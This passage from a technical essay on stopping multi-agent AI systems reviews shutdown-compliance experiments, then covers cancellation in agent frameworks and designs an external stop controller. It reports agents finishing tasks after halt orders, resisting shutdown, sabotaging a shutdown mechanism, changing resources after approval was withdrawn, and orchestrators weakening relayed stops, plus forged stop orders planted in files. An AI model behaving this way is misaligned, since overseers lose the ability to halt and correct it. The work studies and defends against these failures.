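| Gemini 2.5 Flash | command output | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

In the main experiment, the agents ran about 2.5 more commands after the halt order, which was roughly the rest of the job. Those that noticed the order tended to finish the job, write their summary and only then mention the request to stop. An orchestrator that did this would finish its own work before any lead received the order.

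The same models withdrew more often when a similar notice at login told automated agents to keep out, before they had begun the task. GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 runs and GPT-4o in 15 of 20.

Munirathinam also tried a stop that bypassed the model. Code around the agent's loop searched every tool result for the halt notice and ended the loop when it found one. This worked in all 120 runs across six models. When stopping was left to the models on the same task, they stopped in 28 of 120 runs, 20 of them with Gemini. The perfect score doesn't show how the models behave, because the code gives them no turn in which to continue. The code also covers only one loop at a time, so a tree of agents would still need Joshi's rule that a stop reaches an agent's helpers.

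### Shutdown requests in recorded runs

More recent models do better. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them by cutting off recordings of coding agents, inserting a shutdown request and asking the model to respond. The recordings came from 50 tasks or sessions in each of three collections: the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and SWE-chat, which holds real developers' conversations with coding agents. The tests used six wordings of the request at ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests across the seven models.

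The model could stop, postpone stopping, refuse, or first have the surrounding code check the stop request's digital signature. Overall, the models failed to comply with 0.8 percent of requests on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat.

The researchers had earlier run a smaller version of the two benchmark tests with no trusted operator and no signature, so that the request was just text. They also planted false stop orders in files and query results that the agent would read during Terminal-Bench tasks. In those cases, stopping was the mistake:

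| Model, on Terminal-Bench 2 | Failed to comply, signature check available | Failed to comply, no check | Obeyed a planted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

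The signature may not explain the whole difference between the middle columns, because the version with the check also gave the models explicit instructions for handling a shutdown.

A separate model classified the reasons agents gave for continuing, which may not be the real causes. On Terminal-Bench, agents called the request suspicious in 38.6 percent of the non-compliant responses. Most of these responses came from Qwen, and few used the signature check. In another 22 percent, agents put the task first. On SWE-bench, agents gave no reason in about half of the non-compliant responses and said the work was nearly finished in 14.4 percent. Kimi received a token-budget warning with an order to stop at once but treated it as a deadline, writing "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On SWE-chat, 60.8 percent of the failures to stop came after the check had shown that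 the signature was genuine.

These rates describe the models' replies, and agreeing to terminate doesn't end a process. The tests also gave the models no chance to keep the order from reaching them. In experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, which Munirathinam cites, several models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish their task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

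Even an obedient model can receive an order too late. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), the owner of a resource withdrew its approval or changed the conditions while an agent was preparing to alter that resource. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made the unauthorised change in 30 of 36 runs when it was not notified, and in none when it was. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, made the change in 26 runs without a notice and still did so in 15 with one. In 12 of those 15, it had requested the change in the same step as the preparation, before the notice could reach it.

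### Passing the order on

No published experiment appears to have measured how often an orchestrating model passes an operator's stop to its subagents. The closest evidence is about other instructions that must be preserved when one agent hands work to another.

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which an action must wait for a condition to be met, such as a security review before a document leaves the company. One model call reviews the case and identifies the missing approval, a second writes a handoff, and a third acts on the handoff without seeing the full policy. The first call identified the obstacle correctly in all 1,296 episodes of the main experiment. The third call never took the forbidden action when the handoff carried that finding unchanged, but took it in 60.8 percent of episodes when the handoff deferred responsibility for the obstacle.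 Several rounds of compression weakened the description of the obstacle in 97.2 percent of handoffs and led to the forbidden action in 31.9 percent of episodes. Often the handoff still mentioned the missing approval, but as a caveat or a formality.

Sun and colleagues chose the conditions that distorted the handoffs, so these figures don't estimate how often an orchestrator would distort a stop. When they tested repairs to the weakened handoffs, adding an explicit stop label reduced forbidden actions from 81.2 percent to zero, but adding only the unmet condition left them at 73.4 percent. An orchestrator should therefore relay a stop word for word and label it as a stop, rather than include it in a summary.

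Adding an orchestrator can weaken instructions. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) reports that Li and Wang tested compliance with financial policy. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the rate at which policy facts lost their force rose from zero with a single agent loop to 85 percent with an orchestrator and subagents.

Orchestrators also have difficulty confirming that their subagents have stopped. In the experiments for *Governance at the Boundary* (2026), the orchestrator receives a report from each subagent, and its prompt includes the line "you see only that report, not what it saw or did". Such an orchestrator can't verify a subagent's claim to have stopped, whereas an OTP supervisor waits for the runtime to report that the process is dead.

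Training may not have prepared models for this role. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found no public work that explicitly trains an orchestrator to decide when to stop. That decision is about when a task is finished, which is different from obeying an operator who orders a stop.

### The odds for seven agents

At the 95 percent assumed for each agent in the opening example, a given bottom-level subagent stops with probability 0.857, and all seven agents stop with probability 0.698.

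Biyani and colleagues' Terminal-Bench results allow a rough version with measured rates. The next table assumes that a model relays an order whenever it obeys one, which nobody has tested, and counts every response that wasn't classed as non-compliant as a stop:

| Model in all seven agents | Signature check | One agent obeys | A given bottom-level subagent stops | All seven stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
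| GPT-5.6-Sol | yes | 99.7% | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | no | 96.3% | 89% | 77% |
| Fable 5 | no | 77.0% | 46% | 16% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | yes | 88.3% | 69% | 42% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | no | 52.5% | 14% | 1% |

In the rows without a check, the stop order is probably closer to a relayed message. A subagent receives it from its lead as ordinary text, unless the runtime gives the subagent a way to verify that the operator sent it.

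Agents may well be less reliable at relaying a stop order than at obeying one. Suppose an agent obeys an order it receives with probability *a*, and a parent passes the order to both its children with probability *r*. A bottom-level subagent then stops with probability *r*²*a*, and all seven agents stop with probability *r*³*a*⁷. If *a* is 0.99 but *r* is 0.85, these probabilities are 0.72 and 0.57. Perfect obedience, with *r* unchanged, would raise the second only to 0.61.

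### Why the agents fail together

These calculations still assume that the agents are independent, but agents with the same model and similar prompts are not. The six models Munirathinam tested stopped in 23 percent of runs on average. If agents were independent, a tree of seven would then have about 4 chances in 100,000 of stopping completely. But Gemini stopped in every run, and each of the other five models stopped in at most 5 runs of 20, so a tree of only Gemini agents might stop completely nearly every time, while a tree using only one of the other models might almost never do so.

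Shared failures don't necessarily make a complete stop less likely. Take the extreme case in which all seven agents respond alike, again with a 95 percent chance of obeying:

| | Independent agents | Agents that always respond alike |
|---|---|---|
| All seven stop | 70% | 95% |
| Some stop | 25% | 0% |
| None stops | 5% | 5% |
| None stops after a second, identical order | 0.25% | 5%, if the cause persists |

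The advantage disappears when the operator repeats the order. Agents that fail independently would probably obey the second order after missing the first, but a shared cause of failure can make every attempt fail.

Whether a model stops can depend partly on how the order is worded. In Biyani and colleagues' Terminal-Bench runs without a signature, models failed to comply with 31.1 percent of the token-budget warnings but only 3.1 percent of the requests that cited a human overseer. If the orchestrator rewrites the operator's order as a remark about the budget, all six agents below it receive the weaker version.

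An average over ordinary runs may also be too optimistic for the runs that operators want to stop. In the seven-agent example, the operator presses Stop because the orchestrator has misread the task. The orchestrator wrote the leads' instructions, so the misreading has probably spread to the whole tree, and those agents must now judge whether the stop order makes sense.

### Objections to leaving the model out

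A structural stop can fail too. Joshi reports that one of his runtime's stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and that he found no cause. But a structural stop needn't become less reliable with each level of the tree, and engineers can test and repair the code once and use it with every model. Such stops seem to be needed. For *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80 percent of them, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means, whereas in cases of informational or economic harm the gap was mostly legal or institutional.

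Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a system more intelligent than its makers might find a way around any barrier. Killing a process does not change the model's weights, so the next run starts with the same disposition. *ResidualAuth* (2026), a test of whether agents respect withdrawn permissions, similarly scores an agent's decision to attempt an unauthorised action as wrong even if a gateway blocks the action.

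This is a good reason to keep working on dispositions and to keep the stop mechanism out of reach of the model's tools. It does little to justify going without the mechanism, because a badly disposed model is the least likely to relay a stop order. If the runtime always intervenes first, operators can't see how the model would have behaved, so they need separate tests such as ShutdownMod.

Another objection is that a model may be right to doubt a stop order, because anyone who can write to a file or web page that an agent reads can forge one. The models that forged orders stopped most often were also among the most obedient to genuine requests. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, placed text in web pages to halt malicious agents, and every text they tested also disturbed harmless agents.

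With a structural stop, the model doesn't have to judge the order. The operator logs in to the runtime, which checks their authority as it would for any other command. Munirathinam's interceptor lacked this protection because it reacted to a line in a tool's output, so a forged line would also have ended the loop. For agents that the runtime can't reach, a signature on the order would help if each model passed it on intact and the recipient checked it.

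The strongest reason to involve the model is that a clean stop may require the model to do some of the work. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent constructing a building. If it immediately stops controlling its heavy machinery, it may endanger people nearby, and if it first has to dismantle what it has built, parts of it must keep running for hours or days. Subagent A2's half-finished migration is a smaller case, because A2 may have information about which changes belong together that the runtime lacks.

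Some of the non-compliance in Biyani and colleagues' tests may be little more than postponement. On SWE-chat, 18.5 percent of the non-compliant responses agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone, without asking for more time or mentioning unfinished work. In another case, Kimi confirmed that a shutdown order was genuine, then postponed it because it had not yet submitted a finished fix. A runtime that requests a shutdown before forcing one could give Kimi a minute to submit the fix, then kill it without needing its further agreement.

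## What cancellation reaches in agent frameworks

Giving Kimi a minute to finish and then killing it works only if the runtime can kill it. The Erlang virtual machine can kill a process at almost any point. Most agent frameworks are Python or JavaScript programs, and neither language lets a program do this to its own running code. Cancellation is therefore cooperative, as it is for an Erlang process that traps exits, but without `kill` as a fallback.

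### One tool written three ways

Suppose a tool waits two seconds for data and then writes to a database. If the operator presses Stop after one second, the write may still happen, depending on how the programmer implemented the tool.

In Python, the tool may be a coroutine, a function that can pause at points marked `await` and continue later. An event loop, a scheduler inside the program, runs many coroutines on one thread by switching between them at these pauses. To cancel a coroutine, the event loop raises `CancelledError` at the `await` where the coroutine has paused. The lines after that point don't run unless the coroutine catches the error and carries on. Here the tool is partway through its two-second wait, so the write never happens.

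The event loop can't interrupt a coroutine between pauses. If a coroutine calculates for a minute without reaching an `await`, nothing else on that thread can run during that minute, including the code that handles the Stop button if it uses the same event loop.

Agent frameworks usually run ordinary Python functions, which have no `await`, on a separate worker thread while a coroutine waits for the result. Cancelling the coroutine ends the wait but not the thread, because Python has no supported way to stop a thread from outside. For example, if a function takes two seconds to reach a database write and the coroutine is cancelled after one, the caller receives `CancelledError` then, but the thread still writes to the database a second later. Exiting the program in the normal way doesn't prevent the write either, because Python by default waits for these threads to finish.

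In JavaScript, a promise is an object that represents a result that isn't ready yet. A function can pause at an `await` until the promise has a result, but other code can't cancel the function during that pause. Instead, programmers usually pass each function an `AbortSignal`, an object that other code can later switch to "aborted". The function can stop early if it checks the signal, but otherwise it runs to the end.

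| Form of the tool | After 1 second | After 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Python coroutine | ends at its `await` | nothing happens |
| Python function on a worker thread | the caller gets a cancellation error | the tool writes to the database |
| JavaScript function that ignores the signal | the caller gets an abort error | the tool writes to the database |

Subagent A2's shell command is a separate process, so it also keeps running after the Python or JavaScript code stops waiting for it, unless other code sends it a signal.

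### Parents that wait for their children

Cancelling a Python coroutine reaches, at most, the work it is waiting for at that moment. If the orchestrator starts lead A as an independent task and moves on to other work, cancelling the orchestrator leaves lead A running. Lead A is like a process started with Erlang's `spawn`, which has no link to the process that started it.

Structured concurrency closes this gap with a rule. A task may start other tasks only inside a scope, and the scope can't close until all of them have ended. Uwejan and Dogdu (2026), in *Supervision Without Blocking*, credit the argument for it to a 2018 essay by N. J. Smith. Python's standard library has had such a scope, the task group, since version 3.11:

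```python
async def lead_a():
    async with asyncio.TaskGroup() as group:
        group.create_task(subagent_a1())
        group.create_task(subagent_a2())
    # Python gets here only after both subagents have ended
```

If an operator cancels lead A, the group cancels both subagents and waits for them to end. If one subagent fails with an error, the group cancels the other, much like OTP's `one_for_all` strategy without the restart. Unlike a linked Erlang process, lead A can't finish normally while a subagent is still running.

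An OTP supervisor also waits for its children, but only for a grace period, after which it sends `kill`. A task group has no equivalent step. No child may outlive the group's scope, so if A2 catches the cancellation error and carries on, or if its cleanup code hangs, the group stays open until A2 ends, with no time limit, and lead A can't end either.

The rule also covers only tasks that belong to the scope. If A2 is waiting for a function on a worker thread, the cancellation ends the wait, A2 ends and the group closes, but the thread keeps running. Trio, a Python library that Smith created, instead keeps the scope open by default until the thread has finished, so the operator waits longer.

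### Late effects in six frameworks

Khan used small test programs with no language model to measure what cancellation reaches. Each program triggers one stop control while a tool is running, and the tool's only effect is to add a line to a log. Before running each test, he defined what would count as a failure. For cancellations and timeouts, it was a log line that appeared after the caller was notified of the stop. Leaving out the model made the tests repeatable, and each result was the same in at least three separate environments.

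| Framework and version | Cancellation, tool on a worker thread | Cancellation, purely asynchronous code | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | late effect | clean | late effect |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | late effect | no result | clean |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | late effect | clean | late effect |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | late effect | clean | clean, or an error in advance |
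| CrewAI 1.15.1 | late effect | no result | the effect lands, then the timeout appears |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | does not apply | late effect | late effect |

In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on a worker thread had a late effect. LlamaIndex's cancel function raised an error inside the workflow, but the thread kept running. Purely asynchronous Python code stopped cleanly in all three frameworks that had a result for it. A developer who rewrites an asynchronous tool as an ordinary function could therefore turn a clean stop into a late effect without changing any cancellation code.

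LangGraph.js, the JavaScript version of LangGraph, acknowledged the abort, but the effect still occurred afterwards. The same logic had stopped cleanly in Python. The results differed because JavaScript can't interrupt a chain of promises.

The timeout results vary more:

- LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no built-in time limit for a run in the tested releases, so Khan set a deadline with Python's own tools. The caller got a timeout, and the effect landed later. LangGraph.js also had a late effect.
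- LlamaIndex passed.
- The OpenAI Agents SDK stopped asynchronous tools cleanly. If a developer tries to put a time limit on an ordinary, synchronous function, the SDK raises an error while the program is still setting up the tool.
- CrewAI reported the timeout only after the work had finished. The caller waited past the deadline, and the effect landed anyway.

CrewAI technically meets Khan's condition, because nothing happens after the caller learns of the timeout. But if an operator set the deadline to prevent a database write, the write would still happen. The OpenAI SDK's error is more useful, because the developer learns before any agent runs that the limit can't be enforced.

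The same study found that in all five frameworks that can pause for a person's approval before an action, the pause stopped only its own branch, so an action in a parallel branch could take effect before the person decided. This happened in 215 of 1,200 LangGraph runs with real models, on three tasks chosen because they tend to trigger it.

Resuming a run can also repeat an effect. LangGraph restarts the interrupted step from its beginning in both languages, so an action taken before the pause happened twice. LlamaIndex, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI SDK keep completed work and did not repeat it. Temporal, a workflow engine that records each completed step, also avoided the repetition, but blocking work in it still had effects after cancellations and timeouts.

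Khan ranks late effects after a cancellation or timeout below the approval failures, because each late effect involves only the one action that was under way. But a tree of seven agents may have seven such actions under way at once.

Test programs this small can show that a failure is possible, but they can't measure how often it happens. Khan also searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and found 13 reports of failures like those he measured, two of them about cancellation. In one, part of a LangGraph workflow ignored the cancellation error. In the other, a LlamaIndex handler ran to completion after its run had been cancelled or timed out. The second report conflicts with LlamaIndex's clean result in the timeout test, possibly because the handler was running in a way the test didn't cover. The study is a preprint that also presents Khan's own fix, a gate outside the framework, but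 it includes the test programs, so others can check the results.

### The controls that frameworks offer

Zhan and colleagues went through the documentation and released code of several frameworks to list their stop controls. Where their list overlaps with Khan's tests, it covers later versions:

| Framework and version | Operator's stop control | Work already under way |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.16 | cancel one run or many | the run's worker stops, but a tool call may already have started |
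| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.24.0 | cancel a streamed run, at once or after the current turn; limit the turns | asynchronous tools stop at their next `await`; synchronous tools continue |
| CrewAI 1.15.28 | none, only limits on time and iterations | checks and human review come after the work |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | cancel a run; stop after the current turn; stop the runtime | asynchronous tools and code executors stop; synchronous tools and the current message finish |
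| Semantic Kernel 1.45.0 | cancel an orchestration (experimental); stop the runtime | agents that already have their messages continue; the current message finishes |

The OpenAI SDK entry matches Khan's results, so the difference between asynchronous and synchronous tools seems to have lasted through several releases. CrewAI has no stop control, which suggests that Khan cancelled the CrewAI run through Python itself.

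Microsoft Agent Framework is the successor to two other Microsoft frameworks, AutoGen and Semantic Kernel. Semantic Kernel's behaviour would matter most in the seven-agent tree, where cancelling the orchestration would not stop the two leads from working through instructions the orchestrator had already sent them.

Zhan and colleagues conclude that stopping work already under way is mostly cooperative. The exceptions they give involve killing a process, such as the AutoGen executor that runs code for an agent. Cancellation messages between programs are even weaker. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which agents use to access outside tools, the receiver "is not obligated to actually stop the work".

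The frameworks do better at preventing new work. All five have some point where a developer's code can intervene before an action, for example by withholding approval for a tool call or dropping a message before another agent receives it. A runtime could use these points to block new work when the operator presses Stop. In CrewAI this needs care, because some errors in the code that checks a tool call let the call go ahead.

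### A timeout that didn't end the command

Joshi found the same weakness in his own runtime. The 30-second command ran to completion after Ctrl-C in all three trials. He also tested a command with a three-second time limit. The runtime reported "timed out after 3s", but the command kept running, completed its side effect and held up the turn for 45 seconds. When he pressed Ctrl-C during a model's reply, the run ended at once. He tested the time limit and the Ctrl-C during a reply only once each.

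After Ctrl-C was pressed while the command was running, the runtime sent no more requests to the model, as Joshi's rule about a closed entrance requires, but nothing stopped the command.

Joshi also lists ways a stop can go wrong while an approval request is open. If Stop closes the request and the runtime returns "denied, do not retry" to the model, the model may keep avoiding an action that nobody refused. If the request stays on the screen instead, a late click on Allow can run the action after the stop.

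Users press Stop often enough for these cases to matter. Over about three weeks of one person's use, the runtime logged 40 turns that the user stopped and 320 that ran to completion.

Joshi suggests testing Stop in every phase of a turn, then checking that no child process is still alive. The phases are before a request goes out, during a reply, while an approval request is open, during a tool call and during the wait before a retry. His own runtime would often fail that check, since in 15 of 88 test runs, processes that tools had started were still alive one second after the runtime exited. He did not measure how long they lasted.

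Joshi wrote the 30-item checklist and scored his own runtime against it, using scripted replies in place of a model and testing only the mode that runs a single task. The runtime failed 14 items, and five went untested. Joshi had little reason to exaggerate its faults, so the failures are credible.

### Supervisors without Erlang's virtual machine

Several libraries have copied OTP's supervisors into other languages, and a framework's developers could do the same. Uwejan and Dogdu studied four of these libraries, including their own. All four are written in Rust and based on actors, which, like Erlang processes, keep their own data and exchange messages. Uwejan and Dogdu's library runs on Tokio, a scheduler that, like Python's event loop, switches between tasks only when a task yields. They found 24 classes of defect, in seven families, and traced eight of the classes to one cause.

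This happens because these supervisors do several things at once. An OTP supervisor handles one message at a time, so when it takes up an operator's command, it has either finished handling each earlier death of a child or not started. The drawback is that it can't respond to the operator while it is stopping or restarting a child. The supervisor in Uwejan and Dogdu's library avoids this delay because it never blocks, but a crash report, an operator's stop and a restart can then overlap, and the programmer has to write code for every combination.

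Suppose A2 crashes and the operator stops it by hand while the crash report is still queued. The supervisor still has A2 recorded as running, so it attributes the death to the operator's stop. In the paper's library, a child could keep crashing in this way without triggering its restart limit. In one configuration, the supervisor also deleted the specification of a worker that it should have been able to restart.

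A subtree can be orphaned when its supervisor dies. If someone forcibly aborts branch supervisor A in Erlang, its links carry an exit signal to lead A, A1 and A2. In the paper's library, ordinary code in the supervisor's task was supposed to stop the children, and the abort prevented that code from running. The three agents would keep calling their models with no supervisor above them. The other libraries had related faults. In Bastion, now unmaintained, a task keeps running after the program discards its handle. Ractor had a similar fault until a fix in 2026.

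Reusing an agent's identity after a restart can make a running agent look dead. Suppose A2 crashes, its supervisor starts a new A2, and then a delayed report of the first one's crash arrives. If both have the same identity, the supervisor marks the new A2 as dead while it is working. An operator who then stops the branch could miss it, because the supervisor's records list it as dead. Uwejan and Dogdu fixed this by numbering each new instance from a counter that only goes up. Kubernetes avoids the same confusion with its UIDs.

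Two further families of defect affect the stop order and its confirmation:

- Stop and kill signals could get stuck behind a full mailbox, which by default holds 64 messages. The forced kill at the end of a grace period could then wait indefinitely. In the new design, each actor has a separate slot for stop requests, which always accepts a more severe one and which the actor checks before its ordinary messages.
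- Reports that a child had ended could get lost when the channel carrying them was full. The supervisor now owns its children's tasks and receives each ending as a returned value. This is structured concurrency applied to the supervisor's own records.

The revised library passes 241 tests. For two of the 24 classes, the authors removed the fix and confirmed that the test then failed, which is the best evidence that a test detects its intended fault. For the rest, they argue that the faulty mechanism no longer exists. The authors designed the library, arranged the reviews and judged the findings themselves. They found only two of the seven families in the other three libraries, so the count of 24 applies mainly to one program, and they call their list a lower bound. They did not measure how the new design affects speed or memory use.

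### What a program can't force from inside

Even with all these defects fixed, the library can't match Erlang's `kill`, because a runtime inside a host language controls neither the scheduler nor the operating-system process. According to Uwejan and Dogdu, the most it can do is abort a task the next time the task yields, so neither the stop signal nor the abort works on code that never yields.

They also chose to let a stop take effect only between messages, so that a handler (the function that processes one message) can finish once it has begun. Interrupting a handler at an arbitrary `await` was possible, but it could leave work half done, and everyone who writes a handler would have to guard against that. The drawback of their choice is that a stop may have to wait for a whole handler to finish. If A2's handler covers a model call and the tool call that follows, the operator could press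 Stop during the model call and the tool could still run.

A background task limits this wait by aborting any child that exceeds its grace period. The paper's guarantee that a handler always completes therefore seems to hold only until the grace period ends, because a slow handler that yields while waiting for a model would presumably be aborted then.

Greater force has to come from outside the program, and SIGKILL acts on the whole process. If all seven agents run in one Python process, cancelling A2 and killing the process have these effects:

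| What A2 is doing | A2 is cancelled | The process receives SIGKILL |
|---|---|---|
| waiting for a model's reply in a coroutine | A2 ends | all seven agents end |
| running a function on a worker thread | the function runs on | all seven agents and the function end |
| calculating without an `await` | the calculation runs on | all seven agents end |
| waiting for a shell command | the wait ends, but the command runs on unless the runtime kills it | all seven agents end, but the command runs on |

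In the last case, SIGKILL also ends the runtime that could have killed A2's shell command.

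## Building a structural stop for a tree of agents

The stop controller, the program that stops the seven agents, should run in its own process, outside everything it may have to kill. It does for agents what supervisors do for processes in OTP.

### Separating supervision from orchestration

Unlike an OTP supervisor, an orchestrating model both works and manages. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried, 2026) describes a manager model that splits a task into a graph of subtasks and assigns each to a subagent in its own virtual machine. The manager can add, rewrite or cancel subtasks, including running ones. On 36 test tasks, the success rate rose from 25.0 to 58.3 percent as the researchers raised the manager's budget for such changes from zero to ten. Cancelling a running subtask counts against this budget, so a manager that has used it all can no longer cancel anything.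 This limit is reasonable for planning, but it would be dangerous if the manager's cancellations were the only way to stop a subagent.

The orchestrator should still do the planning, but the controller should handle every start and stop. The orchestrator can send the controller a request to start or stop a lead. Pan's *Your Agent Needs a Supervisor, Not a Retry Loop* recommends the same separation for recovery after a crash.

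Symphony, which OpenAI uses to run many coding agents, already has ordinary code above the models. According to *OpenAI Symphony* (2026), a background program polls an issue tracker, claims ready issues and starts coding agents as subprocesses. The tracker, which OpenAI calls the control plane, keeps the list of work that should be under way outside any model's context. InfoQ (2026) reports that agents can open new issues, but a developer reviews them before Symphony assigns them.

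The parts of OTP correspond to parts of an agent runtime as follows:

| In OTP | In a tree of agents |
|---|---|
| supervisor | the stop controller |
| worker | any agent, including the orchestrator and the leads |
| `start_child` | a request to the controller to start an agent |
| pid | an ID that the controller never reuses |
| `shutdown` signal | a stop request to the agent's loop and SIGTERM to its tools |
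| `kill` | a kill through the agent's control group or container |
| `'DOWN'` message | notice that the control group or container is empty |

OTP needs a supervisor process for each branch, but one controller can manage the whole tree, because a branch is only a set of entries in the controller's record. The controller can also signal every agent at once, whereas nested supervisors normally shut down one after another.

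The controller's record is complete only if agents cannot start subagents without going through it. Scarab's *Spawning Child Agents* describes a suitable arrangement, in which an agent asks a background program to start the child and gives its own ID as the parent's. It would be safer for the controller to identify the parent from the connection that carries the request. Otherwise an agent could name another parent, or none, and its subagent would keep running when the branch was stopped.

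### What counts as part of an agent

Ending an agent's loop isn't enough, because the agent may have other activities under way. The controller needs a record of four parts for each agent:

| Part | Example | How the controller ends it |
|---|---|---|
| model loop | the code that runs lead A | asks it to stop, then kills its process |
| open model request | A1's half-written reply | closes the connection |
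| tool programs | A2's shell, migration program and cache server | signals them, then kills their control group |
| timers | a retry that B2 has scheduled for later | deletes them wherever they are stored |

After the connection closes, the model's provider may keep computing the reply, but the loop never receives it, so it can't act on it.

Timers are easy to miss because they may not belong to any running process. AlexClaw's *Supervision Tree* describes an agent system written in Elixir that stores schedules in a database and uses a separate scheduler to load them. Killing a running workflow in that system would presumably not cancel its next scheduled run.

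### The stop as an algorithm

The controller stops an agent and everything below it with this procedure, in which `node` is the agent or branch to stop:

```
stop(node, requester, grace):
  1. Refuse unless requester has the right to stop node.
  2. Record that node should be stopped, who ordered it and when.
  3. Refuse new agents, tool calls and model requests
     from anything at or below node.
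  4. Switch off restarts at or below node.
  5. For all agents at or below node, at the same time:
       ask the loop to stop, close its model request,
       send SIGTERM to its tools and delete its timers.
  6. Wait until everything has ended or grace has run out.
  7. Kill whatever is left by control group or container.
  8. Check each agent at or below node.
  9. Report each as stopped, still running or unknown.
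```

Step 2 lets the stop survive a controller crash. When the controller restarts, it reads the recorded stop order and continues from step 3, so every later step must be safe to repeat. Step 4 comes before the first signal because systemd, Kubernetes or an OTP supervisor could otherwise replace an agent as soon as it ended.

Step 3 conflicts with a clean exit if an agent needs its model to clean up. The controller could allow such an agent a few more model requests and a short list of tools until the grace period ends. The programmer should choose the tools in advance. Most agents should not get this exception, since a misguided agent may use it to continue its task.

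A subagent may be starting just as the stop arrives. The start procedure handles this case if it does things in the right order:

```
start(parent, task):
  a. Add the new agent to the record, below parent.
  b. Create its process, frozen, in a control group inside parent's branch.
  c. Look for a recorded stop on the agent or anything above it.
  d. If there is one, kill the process. Otherwise let it run.
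```

If step c finds a stop, the start procedure kills the new process itself. If it finds none, any later stop will find the agent already in the record. This works only if both procedures use the same record and always read its latest version. With a delayed copy, like the one Kubernetes' garbage collector uses, a stop could miss a new agent.

### Seven agents and an eighth on the way

Suppose lead A asks for another subagent, A3, just before the operator stops the whole run with a grace period of 10 seconds. A2's migration program undoes its changes on SIGTERM, but its cache server ignores the signal. With plausible but invented times, the stop goes like this:

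| Time | Stop controller | Agents and tools |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 s | adds A3 to the record and creates its frozen process | all seven agents are working |
| 0 s | records the operator's stop | A3 is still frozen |
| 0.01 s | refuses new work and switches off restarts | lead B tries to start a tool and gets a refusal |
| 0.02 s | signals all the agents and tools | A1 and B2 lose their half-written replies |
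| 0.03 s | finds the stop while starting A3 and kills it | A3 ends without having run |
| 0.5 s | waits | all the agents except A2 have saved their transcripts and ended |
| 3 s | waits | the migration program has undone its changes, and A2 ends |
| 10 s | kills the run's control group | the cache server ends |
| 10.1 s | finds the control group empty and reports | B1's remote job may still be in its queue |

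Even if all seven agents ignored the request, the stop would take about 10 seconds, because their grace periods overlap. The controller can then report every agent as stopped, but it should list B1's job as unknown if the job is in its record.

### Why "unknown" needs its own answer

An agent that the controller can't find may still be running, so the controller shouldn't treat it as stopped. A similar assumption caused problems in Sagents, an Elixir library in which each agent is an OTP process. According to the Sagents *Changelog*, each machine's registry of agents disappears early in a shutdown, while the machine still accepts requests. Lookups then returned the same answer as when nothing was running. Callers responded by starting an agent, which could produce a second copy of one already working on another machine, with both copies saving their state.

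Since version 0.12.0, the library has reported an unavailable registry as a separate error. According to the changelog, programs that treat that error as "not running" will still create duplicates. During a stop, the same mistake would lead the operator to believe that a running agent had ended.

The subagent interface that Nous Research provides for its Hermes agent has the right status values for cancellation. Cancelling a subagent returns `CANCEL_REQUESTED`, and there are separate states for `CANCELLED` and `UNKNOWN`. The interface reports a cancellation as complete only after a later query finds a final state. However, cancellation is cooperative and takes effect at the subagent's "next safe boundary".

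The specification of cortexfs, another agent runtime, has the opposite strengths. It puts each child agent in its own control group. To cancel one, it marks the child as stopping, closes its sockets, sends SIGTERM, waits, and sends SIGKILL if necessary. It then marks the child as cancelled without checking that the process has exited, so a process stuck in uninterruptible sleep would count as cancelled.

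The controller should display "stopped" for a whole tree only if every agent in it has stopped. If any agent is still running, the tree counts as running. If no agent is known to be running but the state of at least one is unknown, the tree's state is unknown.

### Leases for machines out of reach

Suppose lead B's branch runs on a second machine, and the connection fails before the stop order arrives. Without a lease, the controller could report the branch's status as unknown forever. A lease is a permission that expires unless renewed, so the controller can calculate when the branch must have ended.

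A small guard program on the second machine enforces the lease:

1. The guard asks the controller for a lease and notes the time on its own clock.
2. If no stop applies, the controller grants a lease of *L* seconds and notes the time on its clock.
3. The guard counts *L* seconds from its request, and the controller counts from the grant.
4. If the guard hasn't received a new lease when the old one expires, it stops the branch.

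The guard made its request before the controller granted it, so the guard's lease runs out first even if the reply took a long time to arrive. The two clocks don't have to show the same time, but they must run at nearly the same speed. If the controller granted the last lease at time *g*, the clocks' speeds differ by at most a fraction *d*, and the guard needs at most *k* seconds to end the branch, the branch has ended by about

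*g* + *L*(1 + *d*) + *k*.

With a 30-second lease, a 1 percent difference between the clocks and 5 seconds to kill the agents, this is 35.3 seconds after the last grant. The controller can then change its report from unknown to stopped, provided the guard was working. If someone suspends the second machine and resumes it an hour later, its agents may act briefly before the guard notices that the lease has expired. An effect gate that also checked the lease would block those actions.

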